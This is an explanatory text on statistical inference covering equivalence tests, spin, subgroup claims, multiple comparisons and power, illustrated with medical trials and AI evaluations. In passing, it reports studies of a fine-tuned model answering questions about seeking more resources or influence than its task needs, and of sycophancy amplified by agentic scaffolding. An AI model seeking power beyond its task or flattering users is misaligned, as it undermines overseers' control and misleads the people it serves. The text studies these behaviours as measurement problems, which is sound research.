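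For replications, Lakens describes a different limit, proposed by Uri Simonsohn in 2015, which is the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. In one example, a study with 21 people in each group found that seeing organic food made people judge others more harshly. In a replication with 184 people, the groups differed by only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.38. A smaller effect might still exist, but the original study would have been too small to detect it reliably.

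Researchers should fix the limit before they see the data, because otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to contain their interval. They also have to choose its units carefully. A limit of 2 percentage points may be reasonable for the share of coding tasks a model solves. But if the old model gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, a new model that gives it in 2.5% would be within the same limit, even though it does so two and a half times as often. A developer who bears little of the harm has a reason to prefer a wide limit here, so a regulator or another outsider should set it.

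### Equivalence tests of language models

Storing a language model's internal numbers with fewer bits makes it cheaper to run, but may make its answers worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) tested this on a small Alibaba model. Kaplan gave each version the same 220 prompts and had another language model rate the answers from 1 to 7. Before the run, he set a limit of 0.3 points in either direction. Using 4 bits instead of 16 changed the average rating by +0.01 points (95% interval −0.10 to +0.12), well within the limit. Using 3 bits lowered it by 0.70 points (0.55 to 0.85).

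An insensitive test makes different methods look equivalent, so Kaplan included two cruder shortcuts that he already knew were harmful, and the ratings fell clearly for both. He also included a method that should mathematically leave the quality of the answers unchanged. On a second model, from Meta, this method lowered the average rating by 0.14 points (0.01 to 0.27), which he could not explain. Given that range, the loss was statistically significant but within the limit.

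His results for separate subjects are less conclusive than he suggests. On the 40 Chinese prompts, the interval for the 4-bit version of Alibaba's model ran from −0.42 to +0.10. That leaves open a loss of more than 0.3 points, so the result is undecided by his own rule. Yet he concludes that the 4-bit version is indistinguishable from the full model at 0.3 points in every subject. This treats "not significantly different" as "equivalent", which he warns readers not to do.

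A claim of equivalence also covers only the conditions of the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a later paper about safety, tests a model trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. Kaplan asked the model questions about whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. When it could reason before answering, its rate of acceptable answers was within 3 points of the rate for a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points lower. In this study, Kaplan did not set his limits before taking the measurements. Instead, he reported for each null result the narrowest limit at which it would count as equivalence, so readers can compare that limit with their own.

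### Can anything rescue a failed primary endpoint?

Researchers who have spent years on a trial usually look further when its main result shows no effect. *The Primary Outcome Fails* (Pocock and Stone, 2016) lists twelve questions for them to ask. What they can still claim after a favourable answer depends on the question.

| What a favourable answer can rescue | Questions |
|---|---|
| The original claim, as still undecided | Is there some sign of a benefit? Was the trial underpowered? Is there better evidence from elsewhere? Is there a strong biological reason to expect a benefit? |
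| The case for another trial | Was the outcome wrong? The patients? The dose? Did the researchers run the trial badly? Did some subgroup benefit? |
| A different claim from the same data | Is the treatment at least no worse than the existing one? Do secondary endpoints show a benefit? Do other analyses? |

The TORCH trial compared two combined inhaled drugs with a placebo in people with chronic lung disease. The p-value for deaths, the primary endpoint, was 0.052, and patients on the drugs did significantly better on all the other outcomes. Pocock and Stone think this trial deserved a more constructive reading than "negative". They contrast it with a trial in stroke patients, in which those on a new drug had slightly more strokes, heart attacks and related deaths than those on aspirin, and the confidence interval excluded a reduction of more than 6%. The investigators stopped that trial early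 because little possible benefit remained.

Small trials are often worth repeating. In a trial of the drug bisoprolol with 621 heart-failure patients, the death rate was 20% lower than on placebo, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 15% higher. The sponsors ran another trial with 2,647 patients and found a 34% reduction, which was within the first trial's interval. A biological rationale is a much weaker reason to repeat a trial, because almost every drug that reaches a large trial has one and many of them still fail.

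A poorly chosen outcome can hide a real benefit. In a trial of the blood thinner cangrelor, the definition of a heart attack missed attacks that occurred soon after a procedure to open blocked arteries. Researchers used a more careful definition in the next trial, found 22% fewer deaths, heart attacks and similar events (p = 0.005), and got the drug approved in the United States and Europe. The evidence came from the new trial, since the new definition had only suggested what to test. Pocock and Stone are more sceptical of benefits in a subgroup, and struggle to think of one from a negative trial that a later trial confirmed.

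A study that finds no difference between two treatments can sometimes still show that one is not much worse than the other. In a trial of two drugs given after a heart attack, valsartan did not reduce deaths compared with captopril. But the confidence interval for the death rate with valsartan ran from 10% lower to 11% higher than with captopril, and the researchers had said beforehand that they would accept an increase of up to 13%. They could therefore conclude that any increase in deaths was within that limit, which is useful for patients who can't tolerate captopril. This is called a noninferiority test, and it is half of an equivalence test because it checks only the limit on the harmful side. Researchers usually can't justify such a claim unless they set the limit in advance.

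### Strict and permissive readings

On a strict view, once the primary endpoint has failed, every other finding can only suggest hypotheses for later studies, because researchers have many chances to find something favourable. If a useless drug is tested on ten independent secondary endpoints, it has about a 22% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one. Different subgroups, ways of counting events and sets of patients add more chances. A researcher who went through all twelve questions looking for good news would usually find some.

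Pocock and Stone accept this rule for most trials but allow exceptions when the evidence as a whole is strong. In a trial that compared two blood pressure drugs, amlodipine and atenolol, the primary endpoint combined heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, and its p-value was 0.11. Yet patients on amlodipine had 23% fewer strokes (p < 0.001) and 11% fewer deaths overall (p = 0.02). Pocock and Stone consider it odd that the primary endpoint left out strokes, a major danger of high blood pressure, and think the results justify advising doctors against using atenolol first. Applying the rule strictly would risk leaving patients on the worse drug until another large trial could be run.

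The stroke result would remain significant even after a strict correction for ten endpoints, which requires a p-value below 0.005, but the result for deaths would not and needs support from other evidence. A sensible compromise is to let a secondary finding change people's minds if it survives a correction for all the findings the researchers could have reported instead and fits the evidence from other studies. Researchers should still say that the primary endpoint failed, and a regulator will still usually refuse to approve a drug on such evidence. The FDA made an exception for the heart drug carvedilol, perhaps because deaths, which had fallen, were the primary endpoint until the investigators changed it during the trial.

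The lung-disease trial's p-value of 0.052 is hard to interpret only if the reader treats 0.05 as a sharp cutoff. By the formula behind the lower of Benjamin and colleagues' two figures, 0.052 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 and 0.048 gives about 2.5, so a reader should reach nearly the same conclusion from either p-value.

For evidence of danger, the strict view, which discounts secondary results until they are confirmed, is the riskier one. A developer shouldn't be able to declare a safeguard effective because one of ten secondary endpoints happened to improve. But if a model is suspected of helping people make poisons, a government institute that sees a worrying secondary result may have good reason to take precautions before anyone confirms it, because a missed danger could be much worse than a false alarm. Readers face the same choice between interpretations with the 2025 laboratory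 trial of AI help for novices, whose main result was null.

### How often researchers present null trials as successes

Many researchers present null results more favorably than even a permissive reading allows. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues use "spin" to mean reporting that highlights a treatment's benefit despite a null primary endpoint, or that distracts readers from the null result. According to the medical news site Healio (2012), they started from 616 trials published in December 2006 and examined 72 with a null primary endpoint. MinnPost (2010) reported that more than half of these had conclusions with a positive spin.

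Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues found a similar rate in recent trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer (*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, 2026). They found spin in 25 of 71 trials (35%), including 14 of the 22 with a null primary endpoint (64%) and 9 of the 46 with a significant one (20%). Because only 22 trials were null, the 64% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 80%. In one trial, the p-value for the time until the disease got worse or the patient died was 0.477, but the report described the treatment as an important option.

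The 64% partly reflects a strict definition of spin. Singstock and colleagues count phrases such as "trend toward improvement" and emphasis on secondary endpoints, so they might well object to a sympathetic account of the lung-disease trial too. A phrase like "trend" does tend to mislead, because it suggests that the effect was on its way to becoming significant. An author can report the same hint of benefit without exaggerating it by giving the estimate and its interval instead.

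Spin also influences experts. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment with 300 clinicians, all of them trial investigators, authors of trial reports or reviewers. Each read the abstract of a cancer trial with a null result on its primary endpoint. Those given a version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial than those given a version without it.

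In these medical trials the researchers usually hoped for an effect, so spin made a null result look like a success. A developer testing whether its model helps people make weapons hopes to find no effect, so it is tempted to present a null result as proof that the model gives no help. Singstock and colleagues found unsupported claims of equivalence in only 5 of their 71 trials, but AI developers have a much stronger motive to make such claims. A developer who reports "no significant uplift" should also report the largest uplift inside the confidence interval, and whether anyone had decided before the test how much uplift would be too much.

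## When can a finding made after seeing the data be trusted?

In the office trial, the model seemed to help workers over 50 (p = 0.02), but the researchers noticed this only after seeing a disappointing main result. The p-value isn't adjusted for the other groups they could have picked.

If a model has no effect, each test still has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. With 20 independent tests, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. A study can easily reach 20 tests by dividing the workers into two groups in five different ways and testing two outcomes in each group.

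### Aspirin and star signs

A well-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial with 17,187 patients who had probably just had a heart attack. The trial's main report, *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988), found that aspirin reduced the odds of dying from heart or blood vessel disease within five weeks by 23%. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of *The Lancet* wanted a table of results for different kinds of patients, and the investigators agreed on condition that its first line compared star signs.

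| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Change in the odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | 9% higher |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 | 28% lower |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | 23% lower |

An earlier heart trial, ISIS-1, produced an equally silly result, reported in *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table by EBCTCG, a group that pools breast cancer trials. In the first two days, the drug atenolol seemed to reduce deaths by 71% among patients born under Leo and by an average of 24% among those born under the other signs. Over the first week, only patients born under Scorpio showed a significant benefit.

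The ISIS-2 investigators used the star signs to warn readers about the medical subgroups. Aspirin also seemed not to reduce deaths in diabetics or in people with a previous heart attack, and the evidence for those two exceptions was about as strong as for the star signs. Without that comparison, some doctors might have withheld aspirin from both groups. Yet aspirin clearly reduced further attacks among patients with a previous heart attack (38 of 1,454 had one, compared with 66 of 1,483 on placebo), so it is hard to believe it did nothing for their survival.

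The investigators concluded that the overall result is usually the best guide to whether a treatment helps a particular subgroup. They accepted that the size of the benefit may really differ between biological groups, but thought that a treatment would seldom help one group and harm another once doctors had excluded patients for whom it was clearly unsuitable.

### Testing whether two groups differ

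Among office workers aged 50 or under, 37 of 70 succeeded with the model and 34 of 70 without it (p = 0.61). Although the result is significant for older workers and not for younger ones, this doesn't show that the model helps only older workers, because neither p-value tests whether the two groups differ.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows how misleading it can be to compare p-values. Suppose that two identical experiments give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, and their difference has a larger standard error than either estimate, so a test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.28. Yet most people would call the first result strong and ignore the second.

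*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) explains the right method, an interaction test, which compares the two estimates directly. In the office trial, the model's effect was 30 percentage points among the older workers, with a standard error of 12.3, and 4.3 points among the younger ones, with a standard error of 8.4. The difference between the effects is 25.7 points, with a standard error of 14.9 (the square root of 12.3² + 8.4²). This puts the difference 1.72 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% interval from about −4 to +55 points. The model may help older workers much more than younger ones, or help both groups equally.

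Interaction tests need a lot of data. If a trial has two subgroups of equal size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would therefore take about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect. Most trials are too small to show who benefits most.

A significant interaction test is not enough either if researchers chose the subgroup because it looked unusual. Comparing Gemini and Libra with the other ten signs gives an interaction p-value of about 0.003, which would be impressive if someone had predicted the difference. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and the investigators picked this pair after seeing the results.

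### How credible are published subgroup claims?

*Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) presents ICEMAN, a short questionnaire for judging claims that an effect differs between subgroups. The version for a single randomised trial has five main questions, and the finding about older office workers does badly on all of them.

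| ICEMAN question | Office workers over 50 |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | No, they made no prediction |
| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | They cited none |
| Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation? | No (p = 0.09) |
| Did they test only a few subgroups, or allow for the number? | No |
| If they divided people by a number such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off? | No, they could have chosen 40 or 60 |

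Users then rate the claim's credibility as very low, low, moderate or high. These ratings correspond roughly to a probability that the difference is real of below 25%, 25% to 50%, 51% to 75%, and above 75%. The interaction test counts no more than the other questions, so a tiny p-value can't make a claim credible by itself. The test's p-value cut-offs of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 were a compromise between experts who disagreed. Schandelmaier and colleagues don't know how accurate the ratings are, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings.

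*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) applied ICEMAN to large cancer trials. It found 379 trials with subgroup analyses, which tested 4,148 subgroup effects in total. Only one of the 379 corrected for the number of tests. In 55 trials, the investigators claimed a total of 101 differences between subgroups. None of these claims had high credibility, 7 had moderate, 69 had low and 25 had very low credibility. Of the 55 trials, 29 had no interaction test.

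Investigators seem to search harder for subgroup effects when a trial's main result is disappointing. They analysed about two more subgroup effects on average in trials that missed their primary endpoint than in trials that met it, and were more likely to claim a difference without an interaction test. Some of the low-rated claims have failed when researchers tested them again, though a low rating doesn't make a claim false. The ARTIST trial found no overall benefit from adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy after stomach cancer surgery, but suggested that it helped patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. A second trial in such patients found no benefit.

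Investigators can also overlook the most credible difference in their own data. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* (Martínez-Puig, Báez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) examined four papers about one trial of a lung drug. Three of the papers claimed a total of five subgroup effects, all from post hoc analyses. None was significant in an interaction test, and all were rated very low in credibility. The trial's planned analysis had shown a greater benefit in patients with high resistance in the blood vessels of their lungs (interaction p = 0.0009). The investigators had not claimed this difference, although its credibility was rated moderate.

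Researchers rarely retest subgroup claims. Of 117 such claims in the abstracts of 64 medical trials, 46 were supported by a significant interaction test. By 2016, researchers had tried to confirm only five of those 46, and none of the attempts found a significant difference. Five attempts are too few to establish how often such findings are true, since even a confirmation rate of 50% would produce five failures about 3% of the time. But they do show that a significant interaction test in one trial is a poor basis for treating some patients differently from others.

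### Corrections, shrinkage and fresh data

Researchers who want to test many subgroups can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05, and the chance of any false positive is then at most 5%. Equivalently, they can multiply each p-value by the number of tests and keep the threshold at 0.05. For the star signs, 66 times 0.003 is about 0.2, which is above that threshold.

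The correction makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at a threshold of 0.05 has only a 41% chance at 0.0025, and would need about 90% more participants to get back to 80%. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do when graders score the same answers for both accuracy and completeness. Nobody can apply it properly unless the researchers recorded how many analyses they tried.

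*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) recommends using hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, instead of the usual corrections. The usual corrections widen the interval around each estimate without changing the estimate, whereas hierarchical models move the estimates for different groups towards each other. An estimate moves further when it is imprecise and when the groups seem to differ little.

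If the office model's true effects average 12 points and typically differ from that average by 5, the estimate for older workers falls from 30 points to about 14.5, and the estimate for younger workers rises from 4.3 to about 10. If the effects typically differ from the average by 15 points, the estimates become about 23 and 6. With many subgroups, researchers can estimate roughly how much the effects vary from the data. With only two, they mostly have to assume it, and the adjusted estimates depend heavily on that assumption. The method can also hide a real exception by pulling it towards the average.

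The most convincing remedy is to test the finding on fresh data. A new trial in workers over 50 would need about 40 people in each group to have 80% power if the model raises their success rate by 30 percentage points. But the researchers noticed this subgroup because its result was striking, so 30 points probably overstates the true effect. If the true effect is 15 points, they would need about 170 people in each group. Such a trial could show that the model helps older workers, but the researchers would also have to include younger workers to show that it helps older workers more.

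New data are also the best test of other analyses that researchers choose after seeing the results, such as the post hoc model in the 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices or the reanalyses of an experiment with software developers.

### The best of many AI results

AI developers have even more results to choose from than medical researchers. During training they save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and can test each one with different prompts on dozens of benchmarks. If a new model is no better than the old one on any of 20 independent benchmarks, there is still a 40% chance that it will score significantly better on at least one. A press release that mentions only that benchmark will be accurate but misleading.

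The best score from several attempts is also too high on average. Suppose ten checkpoints would each answer 60% of all questions of some kind correctly. On a test of 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 63.4%, even though no checkpoint is better than the others. In practice, checkpoints tend to miss the same questions, so the errors are correlated and the overestimate is smaller.

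Developers are right to choose the checkpoint or prompt that scores best, but they shouldn't report that score as an unbiased estimate of how well it works. They can get an unbiased estimate by running the chosen version once on new questions, which is usually far cheaper than repeating a medical trial. If they compare it with an older model, they should put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each.

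*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar problem at Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. The paper found that the site let a small group of favoured companies test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival.

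Some of that gain could be real, because users do get a better model if the variants differ in quality and the company releases the best one. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes experiments on the site itself in which submitting several variants gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical, and that advantage must have come from luck.

The site's operators disputed the paper's analysis, replying that every developer was welcome to submit models and that a developer who submitted fewer was not being treated unfairly. But giving every developer the same opportunity doesn't remove the statistical bias. If every company published the best of ten scores, the competition would be fairer, but all the scores would still be too high. The operators could remove the bias by calculating a model's published score only from votes cast after the company had chosen which model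 to publish. They could also publish how many variants each company had tested.

### When the suspected effect is a danger

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives by setting a stricter threshold for each finding. This protects customers when a developer claims that its model is better. But when researchers suspect that a model is dangerous, the stricter threshold favours the developer by making the danger harder to confirm.

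Suppose a government institute tests whether a model helps people with any of 20 dangerous tasks, and each test has a power of 0.8. With a Bonferroni correction, the institute would miss a real danger in any given task 59% of the time instead of 20%. Without the correction, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the model helped with none of the tasks.

The institute can do better by testing in two stages. It first tests each task at the ordinary threshold of 0.05, then repeats every significant test with new participants. If the second test has a power of 0.95, the institute will detect a given danger 76% of the time, and its chance of any false alarm will be about 5%, the same as with the Bonferroni correction. If no task is dangerous, it will repeat only one test on average. It can take precautions while it waits for the second result.

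Medical regulators have sometimes acted on a post hoc finding of possible harm. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* (Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues, 2025) discusses the lung cancer drug durvalumab. Most patients whose tumours were tested for the protein PD-L1 had more than a very small amount of it, and the drug reduced the death rate in this group by 47%. In patients with very little PD-L1, the death rate was 36% higher with the drug, although the 95% interval ran from 21% lower to 134% higher. The European Medicines Agency, which had asked for this analysis after the trial, approved the drug only for patients with more of the protein.

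An interaction test based on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the agency had some reason to suspect a real difference. But the trial did not require PD-L1 to be measured, and the patients with little PD-L1 in the two groups differed in ways other than their treatment. If the apparent harm was due to chance or to those differences, the restriction denied some patients a drug that would have helped them.

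AI researchers disagreed about correcting for multiple tests in early 2024, after OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find information about making biological weapons. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about the steps involved, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, as assigned at random. Those with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers on average, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. After correcting for the number of comparisons, OpenAI found no significant difference and concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. It acknowledged in a note that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome and made no correction.

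Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, objected that the statistical correction had made a worrying result look reassuring. But researchers normally make such a correction when they measure several outcomes in two groups of people, as OpenAI did. OpenAI also published the uncorrected averages, so Marcus could see what the correction had done. And a more accurate written answer doesn't show that anyone could make a weapon.

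Marcus was still right to question OpenAI's reassurance that any help from GPT-4 was mild. The correction for multiple comparisons gave OpenAI a reason not to claim that GPT-4 helped, but it couldn't show that any help was mild. To show that, OpenAI needed to compare the top of the confidence interval with the largest gain it would consider mild. If the biologists' gain of 0.88 points had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.05, its 95% interval ran from about 0 to 1.8 points, so the true gain could have been twice the observed gain. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by naming total accuracy as its only primary endpoint and stating beforehand how large a gain would be cause for concern.

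## What can a study that is too small tell us?

The office trial, with 100 workers in each group, had only about a 30% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit. Researchers can calculate this chance before they recruit anyone. It depends on the size of the true effect, how much the outcome varies, the number of participants and the significance threshold.

### How to calculate power

The variability and the number of participants together determine the standard error. For two groups of n people with success rates p₁ and p₂, it is

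√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With rates of 45% and 55% and 100 workers in each group, this comes to 7.0 percentage points. A result is significant at 0.05 when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 13.8 points. If the true benefit is 10 points, the trial reaches significance only when luck adds another 3.8 points, and that happens about 30% of the time. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the general formula for a true effect D and a standard error s:

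power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than x standard errors. The second term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which is tiny unless the power is very low.

A study has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The office researchers would need about 390 workers in each group to detect a 10-point benefit and about 1,560 to detect a 5-point one. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

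### How much power do AI studies have?

AI researchers used to ignore power calculations. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, collected claims of improved accuracy on language tests and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. On one test with 1,725 questions, a new model's lead had to be about 1.6 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the average improvement that papers claimed was 0.6 points. Studies in which people rated a model's writing also had low power. The most common design, in which three people rated each of 100 texts, could reliably detect only gaps of at least a fifth of the rating scale, given typical variation between raters.

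Those tests are obsolete, but many newer ones have a further source of noise because they test agents, models that carry out a task in many steps with the help of other software. An agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave three open models the same 500 programming tasks in two harnesses and at two settings, ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in total. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs differed even at the setting that should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 word fragments, but then one run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

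The scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, so the difference between two agents run once each has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If one agent is really 2 points better, the comparison has about 16% power to detect the difference. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. They write that most researchers run each agent once.

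Other recent measurements also suggest that small studies can miss real differences. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on a single programming task, detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling different coding agents apart takes between 39 and 113. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) estimates that the chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59% across eight safety tests. Showing that two systems are equivalent can take even more data. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions, but showing that they were equivalent within 2 points would have taken about 2,730 questions.

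### What a weak null result does to belief

Suppose a claim has a 50% probability of being true before a study, and the result is null. At a threshold of 0.05, a study of a false claim gives a null result 95% of the time, so the probability that the claim is true becomes

(1 − power) / ((1 − power) + 0.95).

If a study with a power of 0.8 finds no effect, the probability that the effect is real falls to 17%. If the power was 0.36, the probability falls only to 40%, so the study barely changes the estimate. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims that AI models can improve themselves, calls a null result "uninformative without the power that produced it".

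*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for a ceiling effect, in which models that already tell users what they want to hear very often have little room to get worse. It found no significant correlation (p = 0.77), but it had only six models and would have needed about 29 for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.85 to +0.70, and the paper rightly calls the result inconclusive.

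The 17% and 40% are based only on the fact that a result was null, but the estimate contains more information. The smaller office trial's estimate was about four times as likely if the benefit was 10 points as if there was none, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of a 10-point benefit at 80%. Calling the trial negative would lead them to lower that probability from 50% when they should raise it.

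### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

Gelman and Carlin explain that a significant result from a small study can greatly exaggerate the true effect or have the wrong sign, so it is a mistake to find the result more impressive because the study was small. For example, if two coding agents run once each, the standard error is 2 points after rounding. If the new agent is really 2 points better, the power is about 17%, and the result is significant only when the estimate is at least 3.9 points in either direction. Any significant estimate is therefore at least 1.96 times the true effect or has the wrong sign. On average, the significant estimates are about 2.5 times as large as the true effect.

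| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average size of significant estimates, relative to the true effect | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | about 1 in a million |
| 2 | about 50% | 1.4 times | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 times | 5% |
| 0.25 | 6% | about 10 times | 24% |

The last row describes a real study, which reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 points between phases of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Opinion polls before the election moved by only 7 points in total, so Gelman and Carlin consider even a 2-point difference at the upper end of what is plausible.

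A study can have thousands of participants and still be too small. In a survey of 2,972 people, one researcher found that 56% of the first children of very attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Known influences on the sex of babies rarely shift the share of girls by more than 1 or 2 percentage points. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would be about eight times too large on average. The researcher would have needed at least a million people to study a difference of 0.1 points.

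An exaggerated estimate also makes the next study too small if researchers use it to choose the sample size. If the true benefit in the office trial is 10 points, the statistically significant estimates average about 18 points. Researchers who planned a second trial to detect an 18-point benefit with 80% power would recruit about 116 workers per group, but they would have only about 33% power to detect the true benefit.

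*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations help neither to design studies nor to interpret them, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect is larger than some minimum. Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, says he wouldn't typically use the calculations because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because Gelman and Carlin's original paper urges researchers to do the calculations both before and after a study.

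The alternative test would also have cast doubt on the finding about attractive parents. The largest shift Gelman and Carlin mention, under poverty and famine, is about 3 points, and a test of whether the difference exceeded 3 points would have given a one-sided p-value of about 0.06. But that test gives only a pass or fail, and a reader of a striking result from a small study also wants to know how much to discount it. Both methods depend on outside knowledge of which effects are plausible, and we may have little such knowledge about a new kind of AI system.

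### Power calculated from the result

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate observed power, which is the power their study would have had if the true effect were the one they observed. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that using it to interpret a null result is a fallacy. For a given test and threshold, observed power depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. With a threshold of 0.05, a p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values give less.

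Observed power can mislead badly, and in the two office trials it makes the larger trial look like the weaker one. The trial with 1,200 workers per group (p = 0.62) has above 99% power to detect a 10-point benefit, the smallest that the employer cares about. Its observed power is only 8%, compared with 40% for the trial with 100 workers per group (p = 0.09).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether language models' biases spread to human forecasters, found an effect of 0.023 with a standard error of 0.025. It reports "only 23% power at the observed effect size", which just restates the p-value. It also reports that the study could have detected an effect of 0.063 with 80% power, and gives a 95% interval from −0.027 to +0.073. These figures show which effects the study could rule out.

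*The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that people treat power calculations as always desirable before a study and suspect afterwards. The objection is fair, because the value of a calculation depends on where its assumed effect came from, and a guess based on an exaggerated earlier result is no better for being made in advance. *Bloom* (2025) tested a language model that helps people change their behaviour, without a formal power calculation beforehand. It later calculated that with 54 participants it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.78 standard deviations between its two groups. Readers therefore know not to take its small observed differences as evidence that the two versions work equally well.

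### More sensitive measurements and pooled studies

Researchers can increase a study's power by collecting more data or by making each observation more informative. The office researchers recorded only whether each program worked. They could have recorded the share of errors it corrected, which would distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. They could also have given everyone a short test beforehand and adjusted the results for their scores. If the scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final outcome, this adjustment would remove about half of the variance, so about half as many workers would give the same power. Similarly, researchers comparing two models can gain precision by giving both the same questions.

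When human ratings are expensive, a language model can rate all the answers while people rate a random sample of them. The researchers use the sample to estimate the model's average error and correct for it. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), if the model agrees with people well enough, 100 human ratings used this way are about as informative as 150 used alone.

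Small studies can also provide stronger evidence when their results are combined. Suppose four companies each run the office trial with 100 workers per group and find benefits of 4, 7, 12 and 13 points. Each estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so none is significant on its own. But their average is 9 points with a standard error of 3.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 16 points (p = 0.01). If the trials differed in size, the researchers would weight each estimate by 1/s², where s is its standard error, so that more precise estimates counted for more.

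This calculation assumes that the model has the same effect in every company. If the true effects typically differ from their average by 5 points, the interval for the average widens to between about 1 and 17 points. AI trials probably differ from one another more than drug trials do, since the model may have changed between trials. Pooling also doesn't correct for selective publication. If companies published only significant results, and the true benefit was 10 points, the pooled estimate would be close to 18 points however many trials it included.

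*JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much the verdicts of AI judges depend on the wording of their instructions. The first version tested three judges from one company and reported a null result for judgements of factuality. The later version pooled 24 results and found an average change of −0.057 in its score, almost three times the size it defines as negligible. Ten of the 24 results were too imprecise to detect an effect as large as the one they reported.

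### Adding data until p falls below 0.05

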